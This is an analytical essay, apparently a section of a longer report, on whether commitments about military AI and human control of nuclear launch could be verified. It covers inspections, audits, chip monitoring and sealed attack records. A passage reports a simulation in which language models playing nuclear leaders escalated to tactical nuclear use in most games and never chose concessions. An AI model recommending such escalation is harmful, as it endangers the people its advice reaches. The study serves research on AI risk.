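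Inspectors could rule out an automatic launch route only if they understood every computer, radio link and piece of software that could produce a valid order. New START's inspectors had a much easier job, because building an illegal extra missile silo meant digging a large hole, whereas an automatic launch route might need only a short program and a stored code. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may "have no means of verification of human control" over one another's nuclear weapons.

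A government that wanted to advertise an automatic system would also have trouble proving that it existed. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, consider a state that automates retaliation to convince its enemies that it cannot back down. The state might be unable to show them the automation because it is in software. They compare the state to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. Proving that no such system exists is harder still, because a state cannot do it by demonstrating a single working example.

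Verification is also difficult because governments have good reasons to keep their nuclear command systems secret. An inspector who learned which links carry launch orders would also know which ones to jam, and one who read the code might find a flaw that an attacker could use. According to Su and colleagues, American and Chinese experts already consider spying on nuclear command networks a cyber risk to stability.

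Proving human control could also be dangerous. A state that convinced its rivals that only one leader could order a launch would give them a reason to kill that leader first. Fear of such an attack led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Many governments plan for a successor or deputy to take over, but they have little reason to disclose exactly how.

Even an inspector with full access could verify the software only on the day of the visit. Inspectors could record a program's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code, and check it again on their next visit. A match would show that the machine held the same program on both days, but not what it had run in between or whether it was the machine connected to the missiles. The targeting promises of the 1990s had the same weakness.

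### What the proposed checks could show

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the November issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments could try to do this in several ways, which differ greatly in how much they would reveal to another state.

The easiest measure would be an exchange of doctrine, in which each government explains who may order nuclear use, who advises that person, and who takes over if the leader dies. India has already published part of this information, stating that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use and that an executive council provides advice. Such documents let other governments ask precise questions, such as what would happen if the council could not meet. But they describe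 what officials are supposed to do, and a government can lie or leave out its emergency procedures, which it would have the most reason to automate.

States could draw a clearer line by agreeing on a list of functions that software may not perform, such as generating a valid launch order, passing a warning to the head of state without an officer's assessment, or starting a launch because communications have failed. Negotiators would first have to agree on what "nuclear command, control and communications" covers. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications, whereas the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision making.

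A state could also follow the list literally while defeating its purpose. Its software might show the president a single recommended strike and a ten-second countdown, which would still count as decision support. More seriously, other states could not check whether it was following the list at all. The list would still help the state's own engineers know what not to build.

Demonstrations of two-person procedures would show that the procedures exist and that crews know them. They are better evidence of protection against a rogue officer than against misplaced trust in software, because two officers who see the same false alarm may both believe it. The host state could also demonstrate one procedure and use another in wartime.

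Observers at a command exercise could learn more if the host let them introduce surprises. They might ask for a simulated false alarm and measure how long the officers took to reject it, which would be some evidence of whether people had the time and confidence to question a machine. But the host could prepare its officers beforehand or use different software for the exercise, and it would almost certainly replace real warning data with invented data. Foreign observers at a tank exercise under the Stockholm Document could see the relevant equipment, but watching officers at computer screens reveals little about the programs they are using.

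The strongest of these checks is hardware separation, a physical gap between computers and the launch circuit that only a person can close. Inspectors could trace the wiring at a missile silo without reading any code, and they could choose the silo at short notice. Nuclear powers have built related devices for their own protection. Su and colleagues mention permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. But a state could add a second circuit after the inspectors left, or fit a motor to the switch. It might also refuse to reveal wiring that an enemy could learn to sabotage.

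Crews act as a natural separation on submarines and bombers, because people on board have to act before a launch. Uncrewed carriers would remove that separation. Russia is reportedly developing one, the nuclear-armed underwater drone Poseidon. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, possibly including vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

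A ban on *uncrewed* aircraft and submarines with nuclear weapons would be easier to check than one on *autonomous* systems. Inspectors can see whether an aircraft has a cockpit, but they would have to examine its software to know how it makes decisions. But the ban would also cover a drone that a person steered throughout its flight, and a state could still hide a nuclear weapon on a drone it had declared conventional. Russia would also have to give up Poseidon, which it seems to want to keep.

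Incident notices would be useful mainly in an emergency. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar promise could cover false alarms caused by AI. Such notices would reveal little about whether a state was keeping its human-control pledge, because each government would decide what to report and might be ashamed to admit a failure. In March 2022, for example, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and gave no public explanation for two days.

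National auditors with security clearances could read code that no government would show to a rival. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and for independent auditors to examine those tools. The United States reviewed the safeguards on its nuclear weapons in 2022, and Su and colleagues recommend that such reviews consider failures of AI models. However, audits would reassure a rival only if it trusted the auditors, and China would have little reason to trust Americans who worked for the state they were auditing.

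Another proposal, published by War on the Rocks, is a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. Nobody could measure this probability directly. If the ceiling were one accident in a million years, decades without an accident would provide almost no evidence of whether a state was below it. Governments would have to calculate the figure from assumptions about how their own systems might fail. Doing so could be useful to engineers, but other states couldn't check the assumptions.

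### Does a person's approval mean judgement?

Even perfect proof that a person approves every launch would not show how much thought goes into each approval. Anyone assessing a warning has to estimate how likely it is to be true, which is easy to get wrong.

In an invented example, the chance that an attack is under way in a given hour is one in a million. A detector never misses an attack, but it gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the hours without one. In a million hours, it would detect one real attack and give about 1,000 false alarms. An alert would therefore mean only about a 0.1 per cent chance of attack. If p is the chance of attack before the alert and f is the false-alarm rate, the chance after the alert is p / (p + (1 − p)f), or roughly 0.000001 / 0.001001.

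Calling the detector "99.9 per cent accurate" describes how rarely it sounds in hours without an attack, not how often its alarms are real. An officer who heard the figure might conclude that an alarm meant an attack was almost certain.

A second detector of the same quality, whose errors were independent of the first's, would also sound during the real attack, but during only about one of the 1,000 false alarms. If both detectors sounded, the chance of an attack would be about 50 per cent. If a third such detector sounded too, the chance would be about 99.9 per cent.

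But if two detectors share a fault, their agreement means much less. One danger of using AI to merge satellite and radar reports is that a single flaw in the program could make every source seem to agree. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned of the "false confidence" that such merging may create, as Kimball noted in his Arms Control Association speech.

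Independent evidence also takes time to arrive. A satellite can detect the heat of a missile soon after launch, but a distant ground radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. Su and colleagues note that AI could give leaders more time by processing the first signals faster. That extra time is lost if military plans require an earlier decision. Leaders can also lose a source of evidence. In 2024 and 2025, AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, which Russia might need to identify a false satellite alarm.

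The political situation matters just as much. If a leader in a severe crisis already thought the chance of attack was one in 1,000, a single alert from the same detector would raise that estimate to about 50 per cent. The starting estimate has to come from people rather than the detector, and in a crisis they may be frightened and have only a few minutes.

Experiments offer some evidence of how people use advice from machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some or all of the identifying features obscured. In most rounds, they received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI program after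 answering, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Among people who received AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge makes them more discerning. People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often.

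The percentages measure how much participants relied on the advice, whereas automation bias means relying on it too much. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants were members of the public taking an online survey with nothing at stake, and few knew much about AI. The researchers argue that the public is a reasonable substitute because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, but this argument is weaker for the generals and political leaders who would assess a nuclear warning.

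A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared the public with people at West Point, the US Military Academy, and found that the military group was less prone to automation bias, which supports the idea that training helps. But the study also warns that bad decisions by senior commanders can cause problems even if individual operators are not biased. In 2003, for example, failures in the automated tracking and identification of the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame a series of human and machine errors, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

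Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, examined the advice itself by having three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and the opponent saw the result without knowing it was unintended.

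Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which included threats as well as strikes, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two, simulated accidents escalated strikes or threats that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

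These numbers are a poor guide to what AI would do in a real crisis. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result, and the companies have since released newer models. No humans played for comparison, although he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

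The effect of deadlines is more relevant to verification. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the different scenarios that contained them. A government could show visitors an AI adviser that recommended restraint in a test without time pressure, but the same program might recommend a strike when time was running out. Inspectors would first need to know that they had the program the armed forces used, and would then have to test it under many conditions.

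### Is self-interest enough?

Some analysts doubt that governments need an agreement to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons, since no leader wants to lose control of those weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, now or in the future.

Official statements give this view some support. According to Su and colleagues, General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". In February 2026 a senior American defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon still kept a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. Neither government made its statement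 in return for a promise from the other.

But self-interest can also lead a government to automate retaliation if it fears a surprise attack on its leaders. The word "currently" in Karakaev's remark leaves that possibility open. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliatory launch highly risky and advises states to avoid it. A government that fears such an attack might still prefer that risk to having no reliable way to retaliate.

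An aggressive government might have a different motive. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop Again* that a state could use an automated nuclear system to coerce others, for example while seizing territory. A threat may be more believable if the leader who made it can no longer call it off. But the state would have to convince its rivals that the system was real, which would be difficult for the reason Horowitz and his colleagues gave in 2019. A convincing demonstration would also expose the state's breach of a human-control pledge.

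Self-interest is a weaker safeguard in the steps before the launch decision. Commanders gain speed by using AI to assess warnings and prepare options, and each small addition can seem reasonable. AI Frontiers also warns that AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. An agreement that covered only the final order would do little to reduce these dangers.

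A verified agreement could still help two governments that both intend to keep people in control but suspect each other. Without reassurance, either might put its forces on higher alert in case the other had automated its launch decisions, which would leave it less time to examine an alarm. But weak checks could do harm if leaders trusted them too much. Su and colleagues cite experts who think human-control commitments without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

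Self-interest probably keeps humans in control of the final decision in most circumstances, and no available check would add much certainty. Governments might achieve more by limiting things that other states can observe and that affect how much time and evidence a leader has when deciding whether to launch.

States could agree not to attack nuclear warning and command systems. Su and colleagues point to a possible model, a 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities that included limits on harmful interference with each other's command networks. A state would usually notice if someone bombed its radar, so it would not need inspectors to detect that kind of breach. A cyberattack could be harder to detect or trace.

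States could also make a rapid launch physically impossible for part of their nuclear force. The Arms Control Association editorial recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. States could revive the 1990s proposal to store some warheads away from their missiles. Inspectors could confirm this separation without reading any software. A false alarm or a faulty program could not launch those warheads before people had time to look for independent evidence.

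Storing warheads apart from their missiles would have military disadvantages. The warheads might be easier to destroy in a surprise attack, and a state that began reloading its missiles in a crisis would appear to be preparing for war. China would have to give up the ability to launch on warning, which it is now developing. Submarines would be the hardest to include, because their missiles carry warheads throughout a patrol and an inspection at sea would reveal the submarine's location.

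## Could the commitments on conventional military AI be verified?

Armed forces use AI in conventional operations every day, so other governments have far more to observe than they do with nuclear launch procedures, which a state may never carry out. But they would be checking much looser commitments. The Political Declaration's ten measures and the REAIM recommendations cover what a defence ministry sets up, how engineers build and test a system, and how the system works once soldiers are using it, and an outsider would need different evidence to check each of these.

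| | Political Declaration | A Coruña text | What an outsider could obtain | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional duties | A, B, C, G | Legal reviews, training, a national contact | Policies, review procedures, course outlines | Individual reviews, and how carefully officials make them |
| Technical process | D, F, I | Testing, certification, audit trails | Test methods, certificates, perhaps a demonstration | Test results, training data and code |
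| Systems in use | E, H, J | Accountable people, software that supports human judgement | Visible behaviour, wreckage, records released after an attack | Software settings, and what the operator knew |

The sorting is approximate. For example, Measure H, on well-defined uses, could go in the second row because engineers write the definition, but the definition protects people only if soldiers follow it.

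### Policies, legal reviews and training

Foreign governments can find out fairly easily whether a defence ministry has a policy on AI, because many ministries publish theirs. They can also ask which officials oversee high-consequence systems and what the training course covers. They would find it much harder to learn whether a busy official reads the documents he signs. For the United States, the most useful evidence of this kind is the survey and staffing figures from Congress's own auditor, the GAO. Other endorsing states could ask their national auditors for similar reports and publish them.

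Legal review is the oldest of these duties. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that joined the protocol to decide whether a new weapon would break international law. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), some states proposed an international mechanism to judge new weapons during the drafting, but the idea won little support. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol but carry out reviews as national policy.

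Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that legal reviews can serve as a confidence-building measure while no verification system exists. A state could keep the result of each review secret and still explain how it conducts reviews, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards. Some states have already done so. SIPRI (2017) used answers to a questionnaire to publish the review procedures of nine countries, which included Britain, Germany and the United States but not China or Russia.

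A government can publish a review procedure without following it. If it also announced how many reviews it completed each year, outside observers could see whether it was neglecting the procedure, and it would not have to disclose details of any weapon.

Software updates are a harder problem. A lawyer who approves a rifle can assume it won't change, but suppliers retrain and modify AI systems throughout their service. American policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, but somebody still has to decide which updates count as modifications. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering the exact state of each system's model and tying the review to that state. An auditor could then check whether the software in the field matches the version the lawyers approved, though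 a foreign inspector would need access to the weapon to do this.

Nearly everything outsiders could learn about whether states carry out their institutional duties would come from the states' own reports. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such self-reporting from verification by an independent body with rights of access. Of the 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 that it covers, nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, not even self-reporting or a procedure for raising concerns, and the paper describes such agreements as fragile. But *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that states regularly respect some rules that have no compliance measures, such as the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. Armies can do without either weapon fairly easily,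 but giving up software that finds targets would be harder.

### Testing and audit trails

States could agree on a test standard that replaces "appropriate and rigorous" testing with a procedure and a pass mark. It might specify, for example, how often a targeting program may mistake a bus for a military truck in daylight, in smoke and at night. National laboratories would run the tests and issue certificates, and foreign observers could watch a test or supply some of the test images.

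This would give outsiders real information about one version of a program under the conditions tested. Goussac and Liivoja explain that established test methods transfer poorly to AI because a system may fail when conditions differ from its training data, and an enemy could tamper with that data to plant an error that ordinary tests would miss. Governments also have good reason to keep detailed results secret, since a list of the conditions in which a program fails would show an enemy how to defeat it.

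A program can also work as designed and still cause a disaster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the city of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation which found that the likely cause was old data in the Maven Smart System that still classified the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for over a decade.

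Outsiders could see the ruins and establish what the building had been. To learn why the missile struck it, they would need the audit trail: which database entry the software used, when somebody last checked it, and what the analysts saw before they approved the target. Measure F of the Declaration covers only the data and documentation behind a system's development, so it does not call for these records. The text REAIM published in A Coruña calls for audit trails throughout a system's life, but it does not call on states to show them to one another.

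Buyers are better placed than rivals to obtain test records. Arguello observes in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* that most states will buy or license military AI instead of developing advanced systems themselves. A buyer can make the right to audit a condition of the contract. SIPRI (2026) similarly describes procurement as a way for states to carry out their commitments on responsible AI, provided they deliberately design it for that purpose. An audit clause would let one government examine another country's product, but it would do little between the United States and China, which are unlikely to sell each other targeting software.

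### Purpose, shutdown and responsibility

Outsiders can sometimes tell when a system is used outside its declared purpose. If a government described a drone as a reconnaissance aircraft and it dropped a bomb, the breach would be obvious. But if a headquarters switched a language model from logistics to drawing up target lists, outsiders would see no such evidence.

The ability to shut a system down is easy to demonstrate. A host state could order a drone to attack a dummy target, then have an operator cancel the order while visitors watch the drone turn back. The visitors would learn that the control worked on that drone on that day, but not whether an operator watching several drones in a battle, with an unreliable radio link, would notice an error in time.

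The commitment to human responsibility requires different evidence, because it concerns what a government does after a strike. A government that investigates a mistaken strike, names the commander responsible and publishes its findings provides some evidence that people remain accountable. If a government never does this after many mistaken strikes, other states can reasonably doubt its promise.

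### The same drone with different software

Limits on autonomy itself would be the hardest commitments to check. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that the same drone can attack on a remote operator's command or autonomously, and only the control software differs. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote that converting some remotely controlled weapons to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

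As with nuclear command software, the owner could change the program after inspectors left. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) write that a state can update software quickly and on a large scale, far more easily than it can build missiles. They treat continuous monitoring and control functions built into the hardware as possible future ways to prevent such changes.

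Numerical ceilings are also ineffective for software. To exceed a treaty limit by 1,000 tanks, an army has to build, store and maintain them, but it can copy a targeting program 1,000 times at almost no cost, and each copy will be as good as the original. A treaty could limit the number of drones that carry the program, but that would restrict the drones rather than the software.

Inspecting the software would also give away military secrets. The code might reveal what a weapon's sensors can recognise, how the weapon reacts to jamming, and which decoys would fool it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security that affects every monitored agreement and is worst where checking compliance also reveals vulnerabilities.

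The definition of a fully autonomous weapon is also unsettled. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether a system qualifies. Most specialists treat autonomy as a spectrum, so two honest inspectors could examine the same drone and disagree about whether it is fully autonomous.

Gubrud and Altmann expected that states would find it difficult to hide work on militarily powerful autonomous weapons, because these would need extensive development and testing in autonomous operation. This may hold for large swarms and new types of aircraft, but it is less convincing for a modest addition to a drone already in service. Engineers could develop such an addition partly in simulation, and a test flight with a supervisor at the console may look the same from outside as one under remote control. Altmann reports that the US National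 Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, concluded that arms control for autonomous weapons was "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to change that.

### Limits on things that others can see

Scharre and Lamberth studied past attempts to control weapons, from medieval crossbows to nuclear missiles, to learn what makes restraint last. They conclude that states must first want restraint, which depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Restraint must also be feasible, which requires a clear line, rules that armed forces can follow in war, some way to see whether others are complying, and preferably a small number of states whose agreement matters. They found that an agreement's legal status had "little to no bearing" on its success.

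Most military AI does badly by these standards. Armies expect it to be very useful, dozens of countries can obtain it, and "AI" has no firm definition. Scharre and Lamberth therefore consider a ban on all military AI impractical and recommend looking for narrow uses that states might give up.

They also found that a ban on a new technology is more likely to succeed if it concerns a weapon's intended purpose instead of technical details, which soon change. The rule on blinding lasers, for example, forbids lasers meant to blind people permanently but allows lasers that dazzle them temporarily. But bans based on purpose are harder to verify, because inspectors can measure technical details more easily than intentions. Blinding lasers were an easy case because armies lost little by giving them up and so had less reason to cheat.

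States could avoid the software problem by limiting physical features instead. If they fear swarms of small autonomous drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Scharre and Lamberth compare this with Cold War treaties that restricted whole classes of missiles. Limiting only nuclear-armed missiles would have allowed more conventional weapons, but would have been harder to check.

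Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns, and attachment points under the wings. But he considers a ban politically impossible, since around 40 countries had armed drones in 2024 and would not give them up soon. The war in Ukraine has made these weapons more valuable. Small drones are another problem, because soldiers can turn a civilian model into a weapon in a workshop that no inspector knows about.

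A ceiling on the number of large uncrewed combat aircraft looks more practical. They need airfields, hangars and maintenance crews, so satellites and inspectors could count them much as they counted bombers. States would choose the limits on weight, range or payload. The ceiling would limit how much damage a faulty or badly supervised fleet could do, but it would not keep a human in control of any particular attack.

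### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

States could also regulate what an autonomous vehicle does when it meets foreign forces. The model is an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, after years of collisions and near misses between their warships. It required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. The two navies met regularly to discuss complaints.

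A version for autonomous vehicles might set a minimum distance from crewed ships, require a recognisable signal before a vehicle changes course, and name an office that must answer if a vehicle behaves strangely. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules of this kind for autonomous surface vessels, including how armed systems should signal that they are about to escalate. Such rules would apply to a vessel steered by any algorithm, or even by a person.

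Such rules are relatively easy to verify because the crew of the other ship can record a breach on radar and video. Neither side needs to admit inspectors or explain its code. Disputes over cause would remain, since a dangerous manoeuvre might result from an order, a software fault or interference by a third party. Washington and Beijing could exchange complaints and replies through the AI incident channel they announced in September 2026.

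These rules would cover only a small part of the commitments made in the Declaration and through REAIM. They suit peacetime encounters in open water or airspace, where both sides want to avoid an accident. They do not apply to targeting software in a headquarters. A software update could also change a vessel's behaviour after months of compliance.

### Verification through chips and data centres

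Recent research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on the computers that train and run the most advanced models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines rules for projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. This RAND working paper, which had not yet gone through formal peer review, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.

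Under one proposed scheme, a state would declare its large computing jobs. A verifier would check that each job produced the model the state claimed, and that the model met the rules' requirements, such as passing a safety test. The verifier would also need to know that the state had not used its known data centres for undeclared work or built a hidden one.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather this evidence:

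- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips did;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use, which a verifier could compare with the declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence gathering.

The verifier could also rerun part of a training job on computers that both sides trusted, to check whether it produced the declared result. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not faced a serious attempt to defeat it. The researchers expect that determined states could get round the chip features and external devices until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

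The approach suits large training runs because they cost billions of dollars and require data centres, power supplies and a sizeable workforce, all of which are hard to conceal. It also offers some protection for secrets, since a trusted device could check a model and report only whether it complied. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Its report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines five families of possible agreements. According to IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to it, the report uses deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make its conclusions more robust.

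However, a model aboard a weapon, such as one that recognises tanks in video, can be small enough to train on a modest set of chips and run on a processor inside a drone. Baker and colleagues say their methods might verify limits on military models, but only on those trained on a large scale, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. Checking small projects would mean monitoring many more computers, including consumer hardware, with more precise methods.

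Baker and colleagues say that their methods could verify a rule about 90 per cent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, because a small amount of computing could be enough to break the stricter rule. A developer might therefore comply during a months-long training run and then adapt the finished model for a weapon with a little extra computing. The power sensors could easily miss such a small job because a data centre's power use normally varies.

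Two of the six methods, the chip features and the data-intercepting devices, could in principle account for every use of a large model, including small ones, if the model's files stayed encrypted and would open only on monitored chips. This could matter for a language model that runs in a data centre and helps a headquarters plan operations. The verifier could confirm which model was running and whether it had passed the agreed tests. But to know what officers had asked, it would need the model's inputs and outputs, which the armed forces would guard closely.

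### Sealed records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking for human control after an attack, since they consider it virtually impossible to prove in advance that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. Every attack by an uncrewed weapon would leave a sealed record. In outline, the system would work as follows:

1. The operator's console stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The army keeps this record.
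2. A device with a published design, called a "glass box", computes a digital fingerprint of the record and stores it with the time of the command.
3. Another glass box, aboard the weapon, detects the shot and stores the time and a fingerprint of the weapon's own data. It also receives the console's fingerprint by radio.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the fingerprints during regular visits.
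5. Months later, when the information has lost its military value, the organisation asks for selected records and computes their fingerprints again. If anyone has altered a record, the two will not match.

The command must come before the shot, and the console's fingerprint aboard the weapon shows that the console and the weapon were in contact. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible relative to that of the weapons, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. He suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the fingerprints before any treaty exists, which would make the system a non-binding confidence-building measure backed by evidence.

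Gubrud and Altmann's claim that a stolen database of fingerprints would yield only gibberish seems slightly too optimistic. Nobody could reconstruct a record from its fingerprint, but a thief could tell from the attached times how many attacks an army had made and when.

Verification would also require a definite rule to check the records against. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator "selects" a target by moving a cursor over it, or merely by saying "go" when the machine offers only one. Their own standard requires a commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Many attacks that used decision-support software would probably fail that standard. The Minab strike might well have passed a looser rule that required only a human command.

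### What a sample could reveal

Inspectors could not study every attack in a long war, so they would check a random sample of records. Suppose an army has sealed 10,000 records and 100 of them, or 1 per cent, show a violation. A record picked at random has a 99 per cent chance of showing no violation, so the chance that a sample of *n* records contains at least one violation is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the records in an archive were violations, inspectors who drew 100 records at random would have about a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one violation. With 300 records, the chance would be about 95 per cent. The exact figures are slightly higher because inspectors would not draw the same record twice. The size of the archive hardly matters if the share of violations stays the same, so a sample of 300 would work almost as well with a million records.

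Rare violations are much harder to find. If only ten of the 10,000 records broke the rule, a sample of 300 would have about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to examine roughly 2,600 records to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

These figures hold only if the archive is complete and truthful. If the army never made records of the 100 illegal attacks, inspectors could read all 9,900 remaining records and find nothing wrong. If it left out 90 of the 100, a sample of 300 would again have only about a 26 per cent chance of including a violation. The army could do this without any technical skill, by using some drones without glass boxes.

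Forgery also defeats the sample, because a matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it. The record may have been false from the start. For example, a program could issue the command while an operator sat with his hands on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and Altmann says that cheating and countermeasures still need systematic study.

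The glass box aboard the weapon is the main protection against missing records. If it detected 40 shots and the console had records of only 35, inspectors would know that five were missing. But this works only for registered weapons that come back. For drones that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station beforehand and that the station compute both fingerprints. The same army would then hold both sources, so they would no longer be independent. Jamming could also cut the link before the drone sent anything, leaving an honest army with gaps in its records that looked deliberate.

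Inspectors could also ask about particular attacks. Altmann lists some grounds for suspicion, such as a reaction that seems too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Witnesses and videos posted online could provide other grounds. An army can keep an attack out of a random sample by failing to record it, but if others filmed the attack, the army would have to explain why it had no record. These challenges would work best in towns, where people have cameras, and worst at sea or at a remote position where nobody survived. The inspectors would also have to establish whose drone carried out the attack.
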